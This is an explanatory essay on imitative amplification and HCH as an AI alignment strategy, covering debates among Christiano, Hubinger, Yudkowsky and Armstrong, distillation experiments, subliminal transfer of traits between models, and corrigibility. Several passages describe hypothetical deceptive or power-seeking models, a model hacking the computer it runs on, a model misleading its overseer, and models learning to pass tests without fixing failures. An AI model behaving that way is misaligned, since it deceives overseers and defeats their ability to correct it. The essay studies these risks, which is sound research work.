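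The argument resumed in the comments on Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021). Yudkowsky wrote that nobody will have a copy of a person good enough to amplify until many years after other AI systems have ended the world, and that imperfect copies will kill people if they are scaled up to do vast amounts of work. Hubinger agreed that this is a fair objection to straightforward imitative amplification. He said that a model isn't safe to amplify, and probably isn't safe to train, if all anyone knows about it is that it behaves like a certain person, because it may well be pursuing a goal that happens to produce similar behaviour.

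A model that wants to imitate someone as accurately as possible might seize more computing power to do it better. Hubinger's answer was to aim for a model whose goal concerns only its own outputs, not the state of the world. He argued that such a model would have no motive to seize computing power, and that some models of this kind are simple enough for training to find. Yudkowsky asked whether he was picturing something more like an old chess program with a known objective than a modern network with a loss function. Hubinger said he was separating the question of which model to aim for from how to get it. They now agreed that resemblance on the training data is not enough, but they still disagreed about whether anyone could obtain the safer kind of model in time.

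Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, start from the opposite presumption. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had that control. A model that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one. Since training pushes the model towards being indistinguishable from humans, they think anyone who predicts such an outcome should explain carefully how it would happen. They examine six explanations and reject them all.

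Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a model able to simulate a human planning must contain the ability to plan, and could use it for other goals. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects, and returns only a plan. Someone or something still has to carry the plan out. If the routine exists to predict what a human would do, a plan for building computers, for example, becomes part of the prediction, and nothing sends the emails or moves the money the plan would require.

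Their reply to the deceptive alignment argument has two parts:

- A deceptive model has to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth and that its answers now affect what it can do later. Predicting human answers doesn't require that belief. A planner inside the network could do its job equally well while modelling nothing beyond the current computation.
- During training, the deceptive part of the network only ever approves what the imitating part produces. A constant "yes" would do that job just as well, so further training should wear the deceptive part away or put it to better use. The planner can't prevent this, because it has only one acceptable choice and therefore no way to control how training changes it.

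They are less confident in the second point because it depends on the network's design. If the same parameters produce both the imitation and the deception, the argument becomes more complicated, though they think a more careful version still works.

These replies suggest that a pure imitator is less likely to commit deliberate sabotage, but they are much less relevant to ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar questions. They also apply less directly to imitative amplification than to imitating one person. After the first few rounds, M is imitating the work of a very large group, so the fact that no human has ever taken over the world is weaker evidence about what a perfect imitation could do. The point that few people would accept extinction applies more directly, if the tree's answers still reflect what the people in it want.

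Cohen and Hutter also limit their conclusion to imitation learners. They consider long-term planning agents, including those trained by reinforcement learning, a serious extinction risk. Developers who tried imitative amplification today would probably choose an M₀ already trained with reinforcement learning, and H would consult that model in the first round. M₀ might then introduce a goal that imitation alone would never have produced. Experiments would be needed to find out whether later models would inherit that goal from the answers they learn to copy.

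## What experiments have measured

A model can't be checked against HCH for a real person, because nobody can run the tree. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using a short program as H. If the program splits every question correctly and every chain of subquestions ends, the full tree gives the true answer, which an ordinary algorithm can also compute. M's distance from HCH is then its error rate against the true answers.

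### Five puzzles with a program as H

Each of the five tasks consists of a set of facts and some questions about them. In the shortest-path task, for example, the facts are 128 one-way links between 64 points, and the questions are about the distance from one point to another. The facts were different each time, so M had to learn a method instead of memorising answers. The program could look up single facts, such as whether one point links to another, but needed M to answer any larger question.

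| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k repeats of the same shuffle? | Ask about half as many repeats, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable, defined from earlier ones? | Look up the definition, then ask for the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Replace the first \* with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
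| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first step, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

M's training answers came from H′, the stand-in model that learned to predict the program's subquestions and final answers. H′ had to keep learning because M's replies kept changing, and H′ had to predict how the program would respond to the new ones. M therefore learned to imitate H′ consulting M, which is the same as imitating the program only if H′ predicts the program perfectly.

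For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained models directly on the true answers. Amplification learned all five tasks and at worst needed modestly more training steps. Direct training used tens of millions of true answers, whereas amplification used none and called the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, so an expert would have to supply at least several hundred times less data. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and M had to produce the training answers.

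The saving depends on how easily H′ can learn to predict H. These programs follow a few fixed rules, but Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples and possibly a good language model as H′.

### Errors at each depth

The way errors pass from one level to the next is easiest to see in permutation powering. A permutation is a fixed rearrangement, such as one particular shuffle of 64 cards, and powering means repeating it. To find where a card is after 13 repeats, the program queries M for its position after 6, queries M again for where a card in that position goes after 6 more, and looks up the last shuffle itself. M learned to answer questions about 6 repeats by copying the program, which split each one into two questions about 3 repeats. The program can work out 3 repeats without M. Questions about 32 to 63 repeats have a depth of 5, and the tree under each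 contains 31 questions.

Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy separately for each depth. M was always less accurate than Amp(M) at the same depth, because M was still learning to copy Amp(M). Amp(M) was slightly less accurate than M one level down, because each of its answers depended on several of M's being right. These two gaps correspond to the two terms of the error recurrence, ε and L·eₙ. L is 2 here because a shuffle never sends two cards to the same position, so if one reply is wrong, the program's later steps can't correct it.

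M could therefore do well on the deepest questions only if its per-round error was small. If 1% of each model's answers were wrong and the errors were independent, M would be right about 73% of the time at depth 5, compared with about 97% if only 0.1% were wrong.

The training schedule depended on per-round error. Problems started at size 8 and grew towards 64, increasing in size each time M matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Those answers came from Amp(M), and the program answered "?" whenever M's replies were inconsistent or inconclusive. Christiano and colleagues excluded "?" from the score because M could otherwise have passed by giving that answer, much like "don't know" in the 64-number example.

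As one precaution suggested by the convergence argument, they also had H′ consult an average of M over roughly the last 1,000 batches of training data instead of the newest version. Early tests suggested that this made training more stable, and it didn't noticeably slow learning.

The second was to choose D so that it covered the subquestions. If they had drawn the number of repeats evenly from 2 to 63, only 3% of the questions would have been about 2 or 3 repeats, which every larger number depends on. They instead chose the number of binary digits first, which raised that share to 20%.

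### A chain that does not end

The program for shortest paths breaks the rule that H should ask only about smaller questions. When asked for the first step from x to y, it begins by asking M the same question. It then gets a second suggestion, either from M again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and uses M's distance estimates to choose between the two. The copies in the full tree would pass the question down forever, so the induction doesn't apply.

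M still learned this task, although the task needed the most calls to the program. The right answers are a fixed point because a model that gives correct first steps will keep giving them. If the model gives a bad first step, a random neighbour will sometimes be better, so the model's answers can improve. Chains that end are therefore enough for convergence but not always necessary, at least when H has another way to find and recognise better answers.

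The test problems were of the same kinds and sizes as the training problems. The results show how well M learned the questions D covers, but they don't test the coverage bound's other term, which is for questions D never produces. They also don't show whether people can split realistic questions, or whether a model can learn how people do it. OpenAI wrote at the time that using a real person would have introduced complications, and that it planned to use one later.

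### Summarising books with real people

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) did use human participants, who were paid labellers. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and a model based on GPT-3 summarised each passage. The model then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until it had a single summary of the whole book. The labellers wrote example summaries at each level and compared pairs of the model's attempts. Above the bottom level, the labellers worked from model-written summaries.

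The labellers' example summaries at the upper levels are close to the data that imitative amplification needs, because a person read the model's answers to smaller questions and wrote an answer to a larger one. But the best results came from further reinforcement learning on the comparisons, which makes the scheme closer to approval-based amplification. At the larger model size, it clearly outperformed imitation alone. People didn't choose how to split the books. Wu and colleagues ran the full tree for every book and never trained a model to summarise a whole book in one step.

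More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and more than 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries by people who had read the book. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the model's work on any of the separate steps, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating up the tree. For example, the model mistook a request for a character's hand for a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* for a marriage proposal. People at the next level saw only the summaries, so they had no reason to doubt it. Letting them check the original text would have lowered L, and Wu and colleagues thought it might have helped, but their models could read only short stretches at a time.

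The summarization experiments also had a problem with changing inputs. At the upper levels, each model trained on summaries by an earlier model, but in use it had to read its own, which were always somewhat different, especially near the top of the tree. The experiments didn't measure how much damage this caused. More training on the original passages generally improved the summaries one level up.

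Training on the upper levels brought little apparent benefit. Models trained only on one group of passages from the opening of each book, and on the summary that combined them, did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. The last large full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug or chance. They found that labellers agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. If that was part of the cause, the recurrence is too optimistic for real people, because it treats ε as fixed, whereas here poor answers from lower levels also made the training signal noisier.

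### People without training, and plans without results

Ought had people split up problems, but it didn't train a model on their answers over repeated rounds. Its head, Stuhlmüller, described the early work as small-scale experiments with participants who already knew the research background, and planned to move on to contractors. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists a later study, from January 2020, in which people split up the task of evaluating arguments about film reviews. The aim was to learn whether splitting up problems works at all.

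Evans and colleagues proposed two projects in 2019 that would have included the training. One would have applied amplification to high-school mathematics, to test whether learning to split problems works better than ordinary supervised learning. The other would have studied neural program interpretation, in which a network learns from a record of each step an ordinary program takes. A third project would have let the model use more computation on harder inputs, in the hope of making amplification more robust. In June 2019 they were looking for collaborators and were not working on any of these projects, so their document contains designs but no measurements.

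EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, tested amplification without distillation. The group gave GPT-3 ways to split up arithmetic problems that the model couldn't otherwise solve.

None of these projects trained a model over many rounds to imitate people who were consulting it. Book summarisation came closest. The more recent experiments below train models over many rounds, but no people answer the questions.

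### Training a model on its own stronger answers

Many of these experiments use on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, and at each word a teacher model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In self-distillation, the teacher is a version of the student with some advantage. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common form in which the teacher sees extra information. The teacher in self-distillation corresponds to Amp(M).

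A teacher model gives a probability for each of the student's answers, which a record of a person's answers can't provide. A good enough H′ could provide these probabilities for a human H, but M would then inherit any mistakes in H′.

*LoOPSD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like amplification. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and running some of the layers twice can make it more accurate without changing its weights. Fan and colleagues searched for the best layers to repeat, used the model with those layers repeated as a teacher, and trained the ordinary model to match it. They then repeated layers in the trained model to make the teacher for the next round. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on school maths problems with a limit of 128 tokens (pieces of words) for its reasoning. It got 33.81% right after the first round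 and 50.87% after the sixth. In a control run where the teacher didn't repeat any layers, the model got 26.38% right after the same amount of training.

So repeated rounds can keep helping, and most of the gain in this run depended on the teacher's extra computation. But some other runs stopped improving or got worse. On a different set of maths problems, the same model fell from 90.33% after the first round to 88.67% at the end. The token limits also make the result harder to interpret. With a limit of 400 tokens, the model's accuracy rose from 74.98% to 89.76% while its average output shrank from 385 tokens to 300, so part of what it learned may have been to finish within the limit.

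Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation* that a student model's gains could reverse during training. The teacher was a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B that was given a worked solution to each problem. The student's average accuracy on competition mathematics peaked at 22.22% after 140 training steps and fell to 9.07% by step 200. As the student changed, its unfinished answers became less like those the teacher would have generated, and the teacher's guidance seems to have become misleading.

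Results were better when training stopped early and the improved student taught a fresh copy of the original model, with no solutions shown. This raised accuracy from 18.06% to 23.98%. But when the new model's next teacher was a copy of itself with worked solutions, its accuracy fell from 23.15%, on a slightly smaller evaluation, to 3.33%. Two models that then learned from this damaged one, without solutions, reached only 6.11% and 5.19%.

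The two teachers had different advantages over the student. The looped teacher gets the same input as the student but does more work on it, as H does when its only help is M's replies. The teacher with the solution has information the student can't access, and may favour steps that make sense only to someone who already has the answer. Imitative amplification would have the same problem if H relied on documents or experience that M had no access to.

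Fan and colleagues also adopted a looped teacher only if it beat the ordinary model on questions with known answers. Imitative amplification is meant for tasks without known answers, so it could not filter out bad teachers this way.

Gains can also level off when the teacher never improves. *Ask to Distill* (2026) used a separate, larger model to teach Qwen3-4B to write code, and generated new practice questions for each of three rounds. The second and third rounds together added only 0.44 percentage points, even when the researchers counted the best result from each round. The paper hypothesizes that questions where the two models disagree get harder to find as the student catches up.

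How often to update the teacher is a separate choice. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports that a teacher that is never updated becomes outdated, while one that follows the student too quickly can copy the student's noise and train the student on it. Updating the teacher at intervals and keeping it fixed in between gave more reliable targets. Amplification in rounds also keeps M's target fixed until the round ends.

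These studies mostly measure accuracy against known answers. The results help show whether repeated distillation is stable, but a model could get more accurate every round without its answers getting any closer to those a particular tree of humans would give.

### Traits that survive imitation

If M₀ has an unwanted trait, later models might pick it up from answers that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated something like this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A teacher model was told to love cats and then continued lists of random numbers. The researchers kept only the numbers and trained a student on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes said the cat.

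*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that subliminal learning mainly occurs when the teacher and student start from the same model. Developers might well meet that condition in amplification by starting each new M from the same base model. On-policy distillation can pass on traits too. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), about 5,000 samples were enough to make every student favour its teacher's animal more than a matched control did.

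*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each student was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained on number lists from the generation before. The original teacher mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first generation, the rate fell by about a tenth per generation on average. These figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced a lot of usable data.

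Testing what the models said could miss the trait completely. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instruction from training ("You are Qwen…"), the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still shifted in the original teacher's direction on every test question. When the researchers added a student's internal shift to the untouched base model, that model began to mention owls, even without the instruction.

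Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In their tests on open-weight models, it appeared when they trained a small add-on to the network, a common shortcut called LoRA, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually weakened or vanished when the test instructions differed from the training instructions. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't say how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether the same explanation applies.

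Traits can also grow over repeated training, but this seems uncommon. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) gave models traits such as misalignment, then repeatedly trained them on documents they had generated. A trait became stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. In the examples the paper describes, using more documents made the trait hold steady or fade instead.

Perfect imitation would remove M₀'s influence from every question of finite depth. In practice, subliminal learning could let that influence survive on questions outside D, since a student trained only on numbers never gets a correct answer about animals to copy. But imitative amplification puts H between one model and the next. If H writes each answer afresh, less of M's output reaches the training data, and the hidden signal may be lost. If H mostly pastes M's replies together, the training data would be much more like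 the data in these experiments.

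## Why HCH was used to state the safety goal

Experimental evidence that a model's answers approach those of HCH would be good news for safety only if HCH's own answers are safe to act on. People usually judge better after they have had time to think, look things up and take advice. Christiano hoped HCH's answers would be safe because he meant the definition to capture that kind of judgement. Developers would like an AI system to follow it, but nobody has a record of it to train on, and "better judgement" is too vague to put into an algorithm.

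### A definition of enlightened judgement

Before he named HCH, Christiano had defined his "considered judgment" about a question as the answer he would give after a few days of work, using his normal tools and an oracle that would tell him his considered judgment about any other question. HCH keeps this structure but replaces the oracle with a machine that imitates him. In the 2016 post, Christiano called HCH the best way he had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. The Arbital version calls it "a pretty problematic model".

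Choosing where to buy a house shows why the definition might fit. A buyer with enough years could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and compare them on safety, price and walkability. If the buyer instead had enough copies of themselves, each could check one feature of one neighbourhood, other copies could combine the findings into a verdict on each neighbourhood, and the buyer could choose among the verdicts. The result might be as good as years of thought, though no copy worked for long. This assumes that the problem can be split into small parts. It also assumes that the copies stay faithful to what the buyer wants, which seems natural for one person thinking for a long time but needs an argument for a tree of copies.

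An older ideal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is what people would want if they knew more, had longer to think and could see their own biases. This describes the result people hope for without giving a way to compute it. HCH instead specifies a precise procedure, but someone has to argue that its answers have the right properties.

Using HCH as the target splits the safety problem into two questions:

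- Is HCH safe, and capable enough to be useful?
- Does training get close to it?

People can discuss the first question without machine learning, by asking how humans with certain instructions would behave. Christiano also used HCH as a standard for judging buildable versions such as HCHᴾ. In his best case, these would be as capable as the underlying algorithm and aligned with the human's enlightened judgement, as evaluated by HCH. He expected these two goals to conflict, because a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests. He left open whether a prudent human could achieve both.

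### Outer alignment at optimum

In his 2020 post on imitative amplification, Hubinger turned this into a claim about loss functions. A loss function L assigns a number to every possible model, and training is meant to make that number small. L is outer aligned at optimum if every model in M*, the set of models with the lowest possible loss, is at least trying to do what we want.

A reader asked why the definition says "trying", since a literally optimal model would surely succeed. Hubinger answered that even HCH would make honest mistakes, and he still wanted to count it as aligned. The definition therefore allows for mistakes while ruling out models that work against people.

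His argument for imitative amplification then has three steps:

1. If the loss measures the distance between M's answer and the answer of H consulting M, on all questions, the optimum is HCH. (As the convergence argument showed, this also requires every chain of subquestions to end.)
2. HCH consists of humans following instructions.
3. If those humans, taken together, are trying to do what we want, then so is every optimal model.

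Hubinger thinks imitation has the advantage in the second step. The approval tree also contains optimising models, so people can't reason about it as if it were a group of humans. For debate, people would have to trust superhuman play in a game where humans judge arbitrary strings of text.

Hubinger studied the loss separately from the network because loss functions tend to outlast network designs. For example, researchers kept training image classifiers on the same task for years, while newer designs quickly overtook the plain convolutional network. A safe loss might therefore remain useful as models improve.

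He cared about an optimum that no model will reach because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it. Online restaurant ratings can go wrong in four ways:

- **Regressional:** the top-rated restaurant in a large city probably owes part of its score to luck.
- **Extremal:** ratings track quality among ordinary restaurants, but a perfect score usually means that very few people have voted.
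- **Causal:** giving away dessert raises the rating without improving the cooking.
- **Adversarial:** an owner buys fake reviews.

Suppose developers know that a loss works well for today's models. More capable models will reach a much lower loss, and at that level low loss may no longer mean good behaviour. If the loss is aligned at its optimum, a model that reaches the optimum will still behave well. Hubinger argues that this almost entirely rules out the extremal and causal problems. The other two problems can't occur at the optimum, but he accepts that they can occur before a model reaches it, for instance if the model is deceptive.

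How much protection this gives depends on the class of models considered. When a reader asked whether the definition should name one, Hubinger agreed that it should. He had used the class of all functions, which he called obviously too large but fully general. The choice of class matters in the earlier example, where M couldn't tell answer B from nine falsehoods. Among all functions, the one with the lowest log loss never tells a falsehood, but the best model that can't tell these answers apart still does, however long it trains. Alignment at optimum is therefore a reason to expect improvement as models become able to copy H, but it is much less informative about what training does with a model that can't.

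### Harm that never appears in an answer

A commenter, Ofer, objected that by this definition no loss function is outer aligned at optimum. For any model with perfect outputs, there could be a second model that first hacks the computer it runs on, or simulates minds that suffer, and then gives exactly the same outputs. A loss that depends only on outputs is the same for both models, so both are optimal. Ofer allowed that a loss could avoid this by depending on something else, such as a penalty on the model's internal workings.

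Hubinger replied by counting every channel between the model and the world as part of its input and output. Hacking the computer is then an output that HCH would not have produced, so the second model is no longer optimal. This solves the hacking problem in theory, although a real training loss would score only the text. Hubinger's definition still doesn't rule out suffering inside the computation, which need not affect any channel. To rule that out, developers would need a loss that depends on how the model works.

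### Which human, with which instructions

HCH can also be safe but useless. A reader pointed out that HCH is trivially aligned if its humans are told to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so a claim that HCH is aligned means little without a stated level of usefulness. Hubinger conceded this and restated his view. He thinks an HCH built from actual people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. He preferred to start with a specific human and ask about the resulting HCH, because nobody knows what strange instructions a given level of ability might require.

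Specifying the human makes the question of HCH's safety definite, but the answer applies only to that human. If that HCH is safe but too weak, and developers change its instructions, they have to argue for its safety again. This is an example of Yudkowsky's complaint in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* about free variables.

One such variable is how much each human reads. Under low-bandwidth oversight, each copy sees only a small amount of information. This leaves less room for an attack, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, to corrupt one copy and spread through the tree, but the humans may have to follow fixed rules. Under high-bandwidth oversight, each copy reads more and can use more judgement, but is also more exposed to attacks. Hubinger thought high bandwidth was necessary and doubted that the low-bandwidth version could do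 much, so the HCH he defends gives up some of the protection against attacks.

### Can careful people add up to something dangerous?

Hubinger was confident in HCH mainly because it consists only of humans, who can follow an instruction not to run arbitrary computer programs. He needs that instruction because a tree can run a program whose purpose none of its members understands. In the earlier PSPACE construction, for example, the program determines the answer, so replacing a kind and careful person with another such person would not change it. A critic of Christiano's approach argued more generally that when copies only follow instructions, the alignment of each copy is irrelevant, and the whole problem lies in the method for combining their work.

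Groups can go wrong without running any program. One commenter noted that human society is also made of humans, yet often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives an example in which everyone is trying to help. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, so one group of assistants suggests increasing the number of views. A second group takes on that subgoal without knowing its purpose, and triples the count by recording each view three times.

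Good intentions can even make HCH less reliable. Joe Collman argued that a debate judge who wants the best for the world might reward a cure for a cancer over an answer to the question asked. An altruistic human in HCH might likewise respond to a subquestion with something more valuable than an answer, and the copy that asked it could then no longer rely on the tree to answer questions.

Copies of one person also share that person's blind spots, so adding more copies doesn't correct them, just as voting doesn't correct mistakes that all the voters share. In a 2023 discussion, a commenter asked for arguments that HCH is good and said that a search had turned up few. The commenter said that human reasoning is unreliable, especially about morality and other subjects where almost everyone is overconfident.

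The best reply is that people can see how a tree works. Someone who had been working with Ought argued that because HCH divides work into tasks a person can understand, researchers could trace a failure to its source and test the few questions that matter most morally. This would have exposed the triple counting. But distillation removes much of the benefit, because M gives the tree's answer without producing the steps.

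### Being close to a safe limit

Even if HCH is safe, a model slightly different from it may not be. For example, one tree might carry out a harmful request only if all three reviewers approve it, while another might do so if any one of 127 copies agrees to help. If the members are perfect copies of a human who would refuse, both trees always refuse. If each copy independently agrees 1% of the time, the first tree fails on one in a million requests and the second on 72% of them.

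Both trees are equally safe as ideals, so we can't choose between them by arguing about the ideal. Developers also need an HCH that stays safe when its members are slightly wrong in the ways that training causes. In one discussion of amplification, a defender described the members of a realistic tree as vague imitations of humans that behave sensibly only in familiar situations and for a short time. The defender argued for studying the exact version first because it is an easier problem. That is a reasonable research plan, but solving the exact version would not solve the realistic one.

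### Keeping a property from round to round

There is another way to state the goal, which never mentions a limit. Christiano set it out in *Corrigibility*, first posted in June 2017. A corrigible system, in his broad sense, helps people to find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed, leaves them in control, and tries to make sure that future systems do the same. The argument runs:

1. M₀ is corrigible.
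2. If Mₙ is corrigible, so is Amp(Mₙ).
3. If Amp(Mₙ) is corrigible, so is the next model, Mₙ₊₁.

Every model is then corrigible, whether or not the rounds converge. Developers can stop training at any point, and they can use approval instead of imitation if approval also satisfies the third step.

A system with slightly wrong values would normally build successors with the same wrong values, and the flaw could grow as it passes from model to model. Christiano argued that a corrigible system with only a rough idea of what its users want would instead help them improve that idea, because even a rough idea includes the fact that they would prefer a more accurate one. He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam, and described corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction.

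The error recurrence can show what the basin picture requires if we redefine the error as the gap between a model and what its users want. Suppose each round multiplies the gap by c (in place of L) and adds at most δ. This now holds only while the gap stays below r, the edge of the basin. If c is 0.8, δ is 1 and r is 10, a gap that starts inside the basin stays there. With no correction, c is 1, and a gap that starts at zero could pass the edge after eleven rounds. A single round that adds 15 could push the system out at once, and the argument would no longer apply. The argument depends on c being below 1, but nobody has measured c for corrigibility.

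Christiano gave two reasons for thinking that corrigibility is easier to preserve than values. First, he argued that a system that acts on what its users currently want will allow correction because they want it to, whereas one that allows correction only as a means to its own ends becomes an adversary as soon as those ends differ slightly from its users'. Second, he thought that judging whether a described plan would mislead someone is much easier than devising a strategic deception, so a system that can do the harder task should be able to do the easier one. He limited this second claim mostly to the training distribution and looked to adversarial training to cover other inputs.

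The FAQ describes the property to preserve as alignment combined with extreme caution about whether the system is aligned and cautious enough. The approach relies on audits to maintain this property. Each new model is stronger than the last but weaker than the amplified system, which occasionally examines the model's reasoning in detail and penalises anything subversive. It was still an open question how to keep alignment intact when combining many copies, and Christiano agreed that corrigibility might not be robust or might be impossible to learn safely.

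A reader found a gap in the third step. To train a corrigible successor, Amp(M) must detect any harmful optimisation that distillation introduces. But training guarantees only that Amp(M) performs well on average, so it may miss obscure cases. The finite-data problem therefore affects this formulation too.

The argument still depends on whether HCH is safe. Suppose M₀ answers "don't know" to everything, and that this counts as corrigible. If every round of perfect imitation preserves corrigibility, M_d is corrigible for every depth d. But M_d gives exactly HCH's answers to questions of that depth, so those answers must be corrigible too. If HCH is unsafe on such questions, some round must fail to preserve corrigibility. A round can also fail when HCH is safe, because a safe limit is compatible with a dangerous M₃. For perfect imitation, the claim that every step preserves corrigibility is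 therefore stronger than the claim that HCH is safe. However, it can also cover imperfect imitation, which a claim about HCH alone cannot.

### Armstrong's objection to "preserving alignment"

Alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that "preserve alignment" isn't a valid concept, because almost every system is aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence which messages people send.

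Let Tₙ be the tasks that Mₙ takes on and Pₙ the courses of action available to it. Armstrong accepted that developers could probably ensure that Mₙ₊₁ remains aligned on Tₙ when restricted to Pₙ. But Mₙ₊₁ will take on Tₙ₊₁ and can choose from Pₙ₊₁, and its good behaviour on the old tasks doesn't guarantee that it will behave well on the new ones.

Splitting up the work makes this harder. Suppose one copy has to decide whether a car may run over a pigeon on the way to an important meeting. The answer depends on whether the bird is a common city pigeon or the last male passenger pigeon, which the copy may not know. Giving every copy the full context would lose the advantage of small questions, and specifying all the trade-offs in advance would require having already solved the alignment problem.

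Armstrong also worried that the models summarising information for H could steer H to almost any decision using only true statements. If the models all had the same bias, they could do this without coordinating. Even a well-meaning H might decide that people higher up the tree would misuse what they were told, and so manipulate them. Armstrong concluded that without a clear destination, the rounds amount to a random walk through possible minds.

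Dai replied that the account Armstrong was criticising had left out corrigibility. Each model is supposed to help the user and keep the user in control, which may be easier to learn, and more tolerant of errors, than a full set of values. Dai added that this might be an illusion, and that it fails if H is a fanatic who doesn't try to be corrigible. Armstrong remained doubtful, partly because he had repeatedly tried and failed to make a strong form of corrigibility work.

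Corrigibility partly addresses the objection, because "Don't mislead the user" applies to new tasks in a way that a rule about pigeons doesn't. But Armstrong's distinction between old and new powers still applies, since a model that has never been able to mislead its overseer hasn't shown that it wouldn't do so if it could.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* develops this concern using the example of a cargo ship. Its builders can test it on a lake as often as they like, but it has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once they have fixed the leaks and drag that lake tests reveal, more tests add little, and they need a theory of how a storm differs from a lake. For an AI system, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped to run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. A slightly flawed system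 that wants to be corrected can point out the flaws it knows about, but it may be no better than its developers at predicting which flaws will appear under those conditions. Adding each observed failure to the training data may also teach the system to pass the tests without fixing the cause of the failures.

### An end state without a measure of progress

Progress towards HCH doesn't guarantee that each model is better than the one before, which developers would like to know if training stops before it reaches HCH. In the 64-number example with an M₀ that always answers "0", the first six rounds move the model closer to HCH without improving its performance on the longest list.

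Abram Demski made a general version of this point by comparing HCH with logical induction, a method for forming beliefs about questions, including mathematical ones, before anyone has worked out the answer. It works like a market in which each trader is a strategy for answering questions and may consult the market itself. The market gives more weight to strategies that do well, and its beliefs count as rational over time if no trader can exploit them too much.

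Demski modelled HCH as a human with a limited version of an oracle that can answer questions about machines that use the oracle. In this model, a single day of the market already resembles HCH, because the traders consult a system that includes them. But the market learns better strategies from one day to the next, while HCH is the amplified version of one person at one moment, who never learns a better way to answer questions. Letting HCH consult HCH doesn't change this, because the result is still HCH.

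A logical inductor provably trusts its future opinions more than its present ones. HCH has no comparable guarantee, either for the rounds of amplification leading up to it or for anything beyond it. Demski hoped that the right assumptions about the human could provide one, such as that people who deliberate eventually notice and fix inconsistencies that others could exploit.

One reader still saw a reason to prefer HCH. Logical induction learns by trial and error, so strategies with their own goals could gain influence and do harm a limited number of times before the market learned to discount them. HCH relies on deliberation, and a strong enough human might keep such strategies out from the start, though nobody knows whether this would work. Demski answered that trial and error isn't sharply distinct from deliberation, which also involves weighing hypotheses against evidence. His comparison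 concerns the quality of beliefs, so even a guarantee that each model knows more than the last would not show that it is still trying to help.

### What Christiano relied on, and when

The 2016 post stated the hope in terms of HCH, with enlightened judgement as the standard. By June 2017 Christiano was relying on the step-by-step argument. In *Corrigibility* he recalled arguing that amplification preserves "benignity", but wrote that he should have been arguing for corrigibility. A system is benign in this sense if it optimises in line with its users' preferences. He wrote that he would be happy if he could establish corrigibility inductively. He republished the HCH post in November 2018, and *Corrigibility* followed it in the same series.

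The 2018 FAQ relies mostly on oversight during training and treats imitation mainly as a way to get each new model started. It states the overall aim as building assistants that can compete with unaligned AI and that only try to help their operators. Christiano narrowed the aim further in comments on a 2019 summary of his agenda, saying that amplification was meant to prevent catastrophes a system causes on purpose, not catastrophic mistakes. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called the goal intent alignment and defined it, without mentioning HCH, as an AI trying to do what you want it to do.

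Christiano still referred to HCH in 2023, when he contrasted the case for amplification with Leike's plans for recursive reward modelling at OpenAI. He wrote that Leike's argument depends on whether teams of weaker agents can defend against a stronger one, and not on the "goodness of HCH", which implies that the argument for amplification does depend on HCH being good. Leike described the key question as whether a smart agent could slip malicious code past a human supervisor who has help from an equally smart AI. Christiano thought it unlikely that either debate or amplification would scale indefinitely without major new ideas.

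His own work had moved to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), getting a model to report honestly what it knows. He guessed that ELK was usually a better problem to work on than corrigibility, because the core difficulties were probably similar and it was much clearer what success would look like.

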